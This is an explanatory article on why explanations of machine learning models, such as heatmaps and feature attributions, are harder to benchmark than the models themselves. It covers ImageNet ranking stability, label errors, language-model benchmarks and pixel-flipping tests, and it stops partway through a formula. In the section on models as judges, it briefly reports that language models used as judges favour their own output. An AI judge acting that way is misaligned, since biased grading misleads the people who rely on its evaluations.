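# Why explanations of machine learning models are harder to benchmark than the models themselves

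## What it means to evaluate a model and to evaluate an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, also called interpretable machine learning, is the study of methods that show people how a machine learning model works or why it gave a particular output. A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to example data. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label such as "husky". Large classifiers contain millions of fitted numbers or more, and nobody can find the reason for a label by reading them. Explanation methods are meant to supply that reason. Many now exist, and researchers still disagree about how to tell which ones are good.

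Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky", and a second program then colours the photograph to show which parts mattered, with red on the ears and muzzle and blue on the background. The label is easy to check because someone has already recorded what animal the photograph shows. The coloured picture, called a heatmap, can't be checked this way because nobody knows which pixels the classifier relied on. A person can use their knowledge of huskies to judge whether the ears are a sensible place to look, but the classifier may work quite differently.

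Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in their survey *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish model evaluation from explanation evaluation. Model evaluation measures how good a model's predictions are, usually by comparing them with labels on held-out data, which the model did not see in training. The score is accuracy (the share of correct predictions) or one of a few other standard metrics. Explanation evaluation measures how good an explanation of a model is, by whatever standard the study adopts. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. They found established metrics for the accuracy of a system's decisions, but metrics for the accuracy of its explanations were still being developed. An explanation can accurately describe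 how a system reached its decision even when the decision is wrong, and vice versa.

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and often one input, and produces an explanation. The most common type is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its importance to one prediction. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$ and the attribution as $e = (e_1, \dots, e_D)$, with one $e_j$ for each $x_j$. Many methods get these numbers by removal. They alter a group of features $S_j$, say the pixels of the left ear, and record how far the model's output falls:

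$$e_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for the label on the intact photograph, and $f(x \setminus S_j)$ is its score after the alteration. If the score for "husky" drops from 0.9 to 0.6 without the ear, the ear gets 0.3. Every pixel must have a value, so the researcher has to replace the ear with something, such as black, the average colour or a blur, and a different replacement can give a different number.

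*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as data and a metric that together represent one or more tasks and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. A metric is the formula that turns performance into a score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, serves as a benchmark for image classifiers and produces stable rankings of them. A protocol is the full set of choices in an evaluation: data, model, metric, settings and the way scores are combined. Two studies can therefore use the same metric but follow different protocols.

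### Kinds of explanation

How an explanation can be tested depends on what kind it is. Yang and colleagues sort explanations by scope and origin. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single prediction. An intrinsic explanation is part of the model, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied afterwards.

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | A decision tree, whose branches are both the model and the explanation | Attention weights, numbers inside some networks that set how much each part of the input counts |
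| Post-hoc | A small, readable model that imitates a large one | A heatmap over one photograph |

A decision tree and a small model trained to imitate a larger one both make predictions, so anyone can score them on held-out data like any other model. A heatmap explaining a classifier's output for one photograph predicts nothing about the next, so the labels used to score the classifier can't be used to score the heatmap.

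Yang and colleagues treat intrinsic explanations as fully faithful because they consider the explanation to be the mechanism. That seems right for a decision tree but doubtful for attention weights, which are one component among many. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that claims of inherent interpretability have to be verified, and they cite several papers that cast doubt on attention weights.

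### The benchmarking claim and the proposed remedy

Yang and colleagues review the literature and observe that each study has its own focus, which depends on its task, architecture (the internal design of the model) or application. They conclude that this makes it hard to benchmark explanation evaluation in the way the field has benchmarked model evaluation.

Their title points to a further problem, the absence of ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which to score an output. They attribute this largely to differences between users. The engineers of a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation to check safety, while the driver needs one short enough to take in on the road, so no single correct answer suits both. This argument is sound but doesn't cover the husky example, because what the classifier computed from that photograph is the same for every user.

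In place of an answer key, Yang and colleagues propose three properties that a good explanation should have.

Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation carries over to new data. For a decision tree, researchers measure it by the tree's own predictive score. Fidelity is how faithfully the explanation represents the target model. For a heatmap, researchers usually mask the regions it marks as important and measure how much the prediction changes. Persuasibility is how well people understand the explanation and how useful they find it. Some studies measure it by the overlap between a heatmap and a box a person drew around the object, and others by asking users or timing them. On this account, developers care more about generalizability and fidelity, and end users care more about persuasibility.

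The remedy stacks these properties in three tiers, with generalizability at the bottom and persuasibility at the top. Each tier gets a fixed set of data, users and metrics, and an evaluator then combines the results, for instance as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_G\,G + w_F\,F + w_P\,P$$

Yang and colleagues sensibly let the weights depend on the application and its users, so two groups can follow the framework correctly and rank the same methods differently. For example, two hypothetical methods might both score 0.7 on generalizability, while method A scores 0.9 on fidelity and 0.5 on persuasibility, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. A developer who weights generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.78 for A and 0.66 for B. A team that serves end users and weights them at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gets 0.62 for A and 0.74 for B.

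The bottom tier also has a gap. Yang and colleagues list the generalizability of local explanations as an open problem, because a local explanation is hard to turn into a working predictor. As a result, there is no settled way to compute $G$ for heatmaps.

### Who or what does the judging

Two years before that survey, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little consensus on how to evaluate interpretability for benchmarking. They proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use.

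Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the researcher counts their errors. A proper baseline is how much another person's explanation would help. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but costs the most, because experts' time is expensive.

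Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that lay volunteers can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations. They might also see an input with its explanation and guess the model's output, or say how the input would have to change to get a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving people. The formula might count the features in the explanation or measure the drop in the model's score after masking. This kind of evaluation is inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or formula being used, and they leave open which formulas suit which applications.

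They also sketched a table, close to a benchmark, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. Patterns in the table might then predict which methods would suit a new task. They admit that filling it in would be expensive because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. However, Stefanowski (2026) reports in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that automatic evaluation dominates the literature.

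Stefanowski also describes a human-grounded study, a survey with 148 completed responses that Zofia Frackowiak ran for a master's thesis. Respondents saw photographs of familiar animals, each with up to six unlabelled explanations from three methods, and picked up to two favourites. ProtoPNet, a method that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, received 1,045 points, against 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE. Respondents had also said which body parts they thought mattered for recognising each animal, and some of their choices closely matched those expectations. For example, those who expected stripes to matter for tigers and zebras were more likely to prefer ProtoPNet. At least some of the points seem to have gone to explanations that matched what people already believed about animals.

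### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that such a survey can mix up, and an explanation can have either one without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents the model's actual reasoning, and it corresponds to Yang and colleagues' fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. For one, a neural network, the heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider. For the other, an older type of model that uses Fisher vectors, it was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was no horse.

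Anyone grading that second heatmap by eye would fail it, and so would a metric that checks for overlap with a box around the horse. But the corner held a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the model's confidence in "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had correctly shown that the model relied on the tag to identify horses, a flaw that the accuracy score hadn't revealed.

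An explanation that looks wrong can be useful because it can expose a fault in the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with explanations that highlighted the snow. In this small sample, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

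Yang and colleagues argue that people may not want a faithful explanation of a poor model, and suggest that measures of fidelity should take the model's performance into account. The horse classifier is a reason to be wary of this. Its heatmap would score lower because of the model's fault, even though the heatmap was the one piece of evidence that exposed that fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to judge faithfulness, because a person who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They add that better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false as an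 account of the model. So even the real-task experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim rank highest measure usefulness, and faithfulness must be tested separately.

### Five suspected causes

Cutting and pasting worked for the source tag because it was a separate object at the edge of the picture. Most features are harder to remove cleanly, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that removing them from natural data can leave artefacts or produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on. They also distinguish ground truth about the data (here, the horse that makes a picture a horse picture) from ground truth about the model (here, the tag that made this classifier answer "horse"). Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires ground truth about the model, which ordinary datasets don't include.

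Yang and colleagues name three possible reasons why explanations are hard to benchmark. They also recommend that evaluators fix the data, users and metrics, which implies a fourth reason, and their title gives a fifth.

1. Diverse tasks. An explanation may score patches of an image, stretches of a time series or columns in a table, and a metric designed for one may make little sense for another.
2. Diverse architectures. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared thirteen attribution methods on eight image models. Two of the methods need attention matrices, which convolutional networks, a long-established design for image models, do not have.
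3. Diverse applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside, where an explanation has to work quickly, with scientific research, where the reader may have hours.
4. No shared protocol. Nishankar and colleagues attribute conflicting findings in the literature to replacement values, datasets and masking thresholds that differ between studies. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, found that even the names of metrics change meaning from paper to paper.
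5. Missing ground truth. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect measures they use rest on different assumptions.

If a committee chose one task, one architecture, one application and one protocol, every explanation method would have a rank. But without ground truth, nobody could tell whether the top-ranked method was the most faithful or only the best suited to the chosen metric.

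## ImageNet: why a model benchmark gives stable rankings

Image classification has the ground truth that heatmaps lack. Its best-known benchmark, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes, and researchers score classifiers on it by a procedure called the holdout method. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats it as the one simple trick on which machine learning turns:

1. The organisers split the labelled data into a training set and a test set.
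2. Model builders do whatever they like with the training set.
3. The organisers run each finished model on the test set and compare its answers with the labels.
4. A public leaderboard ranks the models by score.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score of a model $f$ as its average error over a test set $D_e$ of inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

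Here $\ell$ is the metric. If $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, $\hat{R}(f)$ is 1 minus the accuracy.

Image classification has everything this procedure needs. There is one task, and every answer is a class name. The labels come from people who never saw the models' answers. The metric uses only the answer, so it works for any architecture, and a neural network can appear on the same leaderboard as a Fisher vector model like the one in the horse example.

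The test set should also stay private, because a model builder who keeps checking scores on the same pictures can end up tuning the model to them. But researchers put the test sets of popular benchmarks online and reused them for years. By the late 2010s, the top scores on the ImageNet leaderboard could have come from tuning models to its particular test pictures.

### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by making new test sets in the same way as the old ones. For ImageNet, they went back to Flickr, the photo-sharing site, for pictures from about the same years. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then picked out the pictures of a given class from grids of 48, using instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the final set had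 10,000 pictures. For CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with tiny pictures in ten classes, two of the researchers labelled the candidates and kept 2,000.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Three of the ImageNet models illustrate this:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
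|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The change at the top of the ranking is within sampling error. PNASNet dropped from first to third, and a related model, NASNet, rose from fourth to first. But both scored 72.2% on the new pictures, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

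If model builders had been tuning to the old photographs, later models should have lost more of their lead on new ones, since their builders had more years of scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On ImageNet the two accuracies fit a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

A ten-point lead on the old pictures therefore became about eleven points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but this would not change the ranking.

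More likely, accuracy dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of pictures. All three were correctly labelled, but they differed in how many workers had recognised the class in each picture. In the version closest to the original, 73% of workers on average had selected a picture, and models scored 11.8 points below their original accuracy. In the version with the most easily recognised pictures, the average was 93%, and models scored 2.1 points above their original accuracy. That difference of about 14 points is as large as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks that came after AlexNet. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, also found that accuracy depends on how people choose the pictures. ImageNet models did much worse on a recreation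 of the dataset that selected pictures by caption alone. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to the original team's filtering by the image itself, which favours stereotypical examples of a class.

Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of how accuracy could move so much while the order stays put. Each picture has a difficulty $d$ and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s_j - d)$. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability and always rises. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy of classifier $j$ is

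$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Harder pictures raise $\mu$ and lower every classifier's accuracy. But $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all classifiers, so the more skilled one still scores higher. Recht and colleagues offer this model only as an illustration. It assumes that classifiers differ in a single quantity, and their order could change if two test sets required different skills.

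### A dataset built to be different

The rebuilt test sets resembled the originals as closely as possible. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, instead made a dataset that shares little with ImageNet except its size of 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each. Its classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", don't occur in ImageNet. A program chose web pictures whose captions resembled the dictionary definition of the class, and no person checked the labels.

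Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to recent designs. Because they knew which order to expect, they set the same tuning budget for every architecture in advance, so that they couldn't tune a model toward its expected rank. The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet. Each architecture's improvement over AlexNet was also nearly the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. Ranking nine landmark designs is easier than ranking dozens of close competitors, and when Salaudeen and Hardt repeated training on CIFAR-10, most of the best models had overlapping error bars. Still, it is a strong result that the ranking stayed the same when the classes, sources and labelling all changed.

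In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that model rankings replicate to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures don't, even between similar datasets. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. An explanation benchmark meets the same standard if the better heatmap method stays ahead when the data change, even if its score changes. Rankings of explanation methods often fail that test.

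### Errors in the answer key

Many of ImageNot's labels are wrong, but it still ranked models correctly. Random mistakes would explain this. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the labels in a test set is sound and the rest are random, so that any model scores $p$ on those by chance. A model with accuracy $s$ on the sound labels then scores $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)p$ overall. Since $\alpha$ and $p$ are the same for every model, the ranking is the same as on the sound labels alone.

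Real label errors are less random. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and showed each flagged example to five workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. In ImageNet they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 pictures, or about 6%, and a later expert review put the figure nearer 20%.

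Removing the confirmed label errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged. But the order nearly reversed when the models were scored only on the mislabelled pictures, using corrected labels. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn to reproduce the labellers' habitual mistakes, which raises their official scores.

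They then discarded correctly labelled pictures at random, so that the mislabelled ones made up more of the test set. ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 on corrected accuracy at the original share of 2.9%, but ResNet-18 was ahead at 9%. A company with messier data than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model from an ordinary leaderboard. The size of the reversal is somewhat uncertain, because the flagging algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to propose both the suspect pictures and the replacement labels. This may favour networks that resemble ResNet-50, though it can't easily explain why ResNet-18 beats ResNet-50 itself.

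Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet pictures have several plausible labels. The ImageNet competition dealt with this by accepting an answer if the recorded label was among a model's top five guesses, which leads to odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct. If a picture with that label shows the dog in a street, two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign can all be reasonable guesses and still count as an error.

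*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against new labels that allow several answers per picture. Accuracy on the old and new labels rose together among the weaker half of the models, but the two were less closely related among the stronger half. Several models matched the new labels more often than the original labels did, so the original labels were less accurate than those models.

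### What a score allows people to conclude

A model's rank on ImageNet interests people mainly as evidence about image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from the theory of psychological testing, where a test score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. For ImageNet they separate three inferences:

| Inference | Claim about the model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
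| Generalization | It would do as well on new pictures of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other image benchmarks | Performance holds up across related tasks and data, and different metrics give compatible results |
| Conceptualization | It is that good at image classification as such | The task, the classes and the metric capture what people mean by image classification |

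The argument mostly holds for rankings but fails at extrapolation for accuracy figures, which drop sharply on other datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to limit their claims accordingly.

Under the same scheme, generalization is no harder for a heatmap method than for a classifier, because a researcher can run the masking test on more photographs and average the results. Conceptualization is much harder. Despite the faults described above, matching a label is a large part of what people mean by classifying a picture correctly, whereas researchers disagree about whether a drop in the model's score after masking measures faithfulness.

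Even a valid ranking depends on which benchmark a research community adopts, a problem that Dehghani and colleagues named the "benchmark lottery" in 2021. The problem is fairly mild for image classifiers and far worse for language models. Salaudeen and Hardt note that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on other image datasets well, although rankings do not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older ones.

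### Why language models are harder to rank

A large language model learns from a huge collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, and it can then attempt almost any task someone can describe in words. Hardt's essay describes three ways this makes model rankings less stable than before.

All entrants in the ImageNet competition could train on the same pictures, but developers of language models choose their own training text, and nobody outside the developer knows what it includes. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The advantage disappeared after every model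 received the same extra training on similar questions. Individual models moved by 7.7 places on average in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

The newer models hadn't necessarily seen the test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage over older models when evaluators checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore skill at multiple-choice tests.

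*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks, so two benchmarks ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way. After each model had trained on a benchmark's own training questions, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. A single underlying factor then explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. This is close to Recht and colleagues' suggestion that image classifiers differ mainly in one skill. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the remedy requires suitable training questions and models that the evaluator can retrain.

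#### Merging many tasks into one ranking

Benchmarks for general models usually combine many tasks, and the way they combine them can decide the winner. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks vote and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks, such as HELM, rank models by how often each one beats another across all tasks. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, which a fourth model then joins:

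| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with ten wins each. After D joins, B has 19 wins and A has 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17, but the tasks' rankings give 16). B now leads, although no task's ordering of A, B and C has changed. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that no method of merging rankings can always avoid this while also preserving any order that all tasks agree on and not letting a single task decide the whole ranking.

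If the scores are averaged instead, random label noise in one task can change the overall ranking. The noise keeps that task's order but shrinks the gaps between models, which in effect gives the task less weight in the average. Zhang and Hardt used a program to search for the mix of noise that disrupted the ranking most. The noise it found reversed 54% of all model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six very different tasks, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose eight tasks resemble one another. These figures are close to worst cases, but across the benchmarks they studied, rankings tended to be less stable when the tasks were more varied. Yang and colleagues propose scoring explanations by a weighted sum of three quite different properties, so their score has the same weakness.

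Researchers are still looking for a way around the theorem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews a growing number of methods that borrow from voting theory and points to "single-peaked" structure in one benchmark, HELM MMLU. Majority voting gives a consistent order when voters' preferences have this structure, but some collections of tasks may lack it.

#### Models as judges

The third difficulty arises when a task has no answer key, or when models become more capable than the people who write one. Evaluators then often ask another language model to grade the answers. Hardt warns that such judges favour their own output. Statistical corrections that use a few human labels can help, but if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

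Work from 2026 suggests that the stability of rankings by LLM judges varies greatly from task to task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether rewording the judge's instructions changes the ranking of the models it grades. When judges graded the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. On MTBench, a set of open-ended conversations, the order never changed. This is surprising because correctness seems less subjective than the quality of a conversation. Each comparison used only 100 examples per task, so some of the rank changes may be between models with similar scores. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) found that 7 of 15 pairs of models swapped places depending on the language. GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by about 36 points in English and trailed it by 11 in Spanish.

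Benchmarks with fixed answers usually give more stable rankings. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept only the questions that gave the least advantage to particular families of models. The overall rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95 against the full benchmarks. But on four benchmarks, models within one percentage point of each other swapped places 14 to 24 percentage points more often than when questions were cut at random. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) found larger changes among models that turn texts into lists of numbers, for instance so that a search engine can compare them. After the English test texts were rewritten, the new rankings had an average tau of only 0.555 with the original ones.

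### How much of the contrast survives

Yang and colleagues' contrast between models and explanations holds for narrow prediction tasks if it concerns rankings. ResNet-152 has remained better than AlexNet on new photographs, on new classes and with careless labels. Its 78% accuracy did not hold even on a careful copy of the test set, so there is little reason to demand that scores from an explanation benchmark carry over to other data.

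The contrast with explanations is much weaker for general-purpose models. Evaluators disagree about which tasks to include, how to weight them and who should judge, and Yang and colleagues saw similar disagreements in the literature on explanations. The remaining difference is that model benchmarks can have an answer key. A school maths problem has the same correct answer whichever model attempts it, which allowed Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues to trace a misleading ranking to unequal practice among the models and correct it. When two rankings of heatmap methods conflict, researchers cannot make this kind of check unless they know what the classifier actually used. Language model benchmarks also lose this advantage when they use another model's judgement instead of an answer key.

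## Pixel flipping: one test with many settings and no agreed protocol

Checking a heatmap directly would require a list of the pixels the classifier relied on, and anyone who had that list would not need the heatmap. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that without such a list, researchers can't confirm the scores they compute from explanations either, a problem they call the Challenge of Unverifiability.

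Explanation methods often disagree, so people still need a way to choose between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation.

Many studies use pixel flipping, also called the deletion test, as a substitute for the answer key. If a heatmap correctly marks the pixels the model relies on, replacing those pixels should make the model's score fall quickly. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar by hand when they cut the source tag out of the horse pictures. Pixel flipping automates this for any heatmap.

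### How the test works

1. The explanation method ranks the pixels of a photograph from most to least relevant.
2. The researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels with something else, such as black.
3. The model scores the altered photograph, and the researcher records how far the score for its original answer has fallen.
4. The researcher replaces the next pixels in the ranking as well, records the new score, and carries on down the list.
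5. The recorded scores form a curve. The researcher turns the curve into one number and averages that number over many photographs.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied a version that averages the falls. For one photograph it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact photograph, $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ rounds of replacement, and $L$ is the number of rounds. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) uses the area under the curve instead, so a lower value is better.

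Suppose two hypothetical heatmaps of the same husky produce these scores:

| | Intact | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Over three rounds, A scores (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.3 and B scores (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.4, so B ranks higher. If the researcher stops after one round, A ranks higher, with 0.2 to B's 0.1.

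### The settings

The stopping point is one of several settings that the researcher has to choose. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, describe most of the others:

| Setting | Choices in use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Black, average colour, random noise, a blur, colours filled in from neighbouring pixels | Black may change nothing in a picture with a black background |
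| Order | Most relevant pixels first, or least relevant first | The two orders can favour different heatmaps |
| Step size | One pixel, a few hundred pixels, or a square patch | Small steps are slow and can upset a model in odd ways; large steps give a coarse curve |
| Stopping point | After a fixed share of the pixels, when the model changes its answer, or when nothing is left | Late rounds test the model on pictures with almost no content |
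| Summary | Area under or over the curve, or the correlation between falls in the score and attributions | An area uses only the order of the pixels, while a correlation also uses the size of the attributions |

Researchers can reverse the test by flipping the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good heatmap should keep the score high for longer. They may also rescale the attributions beforehand, which adds another setting.

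Studies combine these choices in different ways. Tomsett and colleagues replaced single pixels with average or random colours and stopped after 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture. Maeß and colleagues filled in removed pixels using neighbouring ones and stopped at 5% of the picture. Wickstrøm and colleagues used noise or a blur and continued until they had replaced everything. Although all three ran versions of the same test, their scores are not meaningfully comparable.

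### Two right answers for one model

The replacement value matters even when the model is simple enough to read. For example, the model $f = 3a + 2b$ outputs 3.3 when $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$. Suppose that in the data, $a$ averages 0.1 and $b$ averages 0.6.

| Replacement value | Fall without $a$ | Fall without $b$ | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | $b$ |
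| Average | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | $a$ |

Suppose one explanation method ranks $a$ first and another ranks $b$ first. With zeros, the $a$-first method gets an AOPC of (1.5 + 3.3) / 3 = 1.6 and the $b$-first method gets (1.8 + 3.3) / 3 = 1.7. With averages, they get (1.2 + 1.8) / 3 = 1.0 and (0.6 + 1.8) / 3 = 0.8. Switching from zeros to averages reverses the ranking of the two methods, although the model and the input are the same.

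Even when we know exactly how this model works, the question "which feature matters more?" has two reasonable meanings. Replacing a feature with zero measures how much it contributes compared with having none of it, while replacing it with its average shows how it makes this input different from a typical one. An answer key would therefore have to specify a comparison as well as a model.

Sarpong and Commey make the same point about explanation methods, many of which have a reference value built in, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. These built-in values also make the test somewhat circular. A method that measures importance by setting features to zero will rank $b$ first in the example and then win a deletion test that uses zeros.

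### Changes from picture to picture

Without ground truth, researchers can't establish that pixel flipping measures faithfulness (validity), but they can check whether it gives consistent results (reliability). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues took their reliability checks from psychological testing. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) note in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that this field has a similar lack of ground truth.

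They trained one neural network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy, and explained its answers on all 10,000 test pictures with four attribution methods. They added an edge detector, which highlights the outlines in a picture without using the model at all. They then treated each picture as a judge that ranks the methods by their AOPC, and measured the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

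$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

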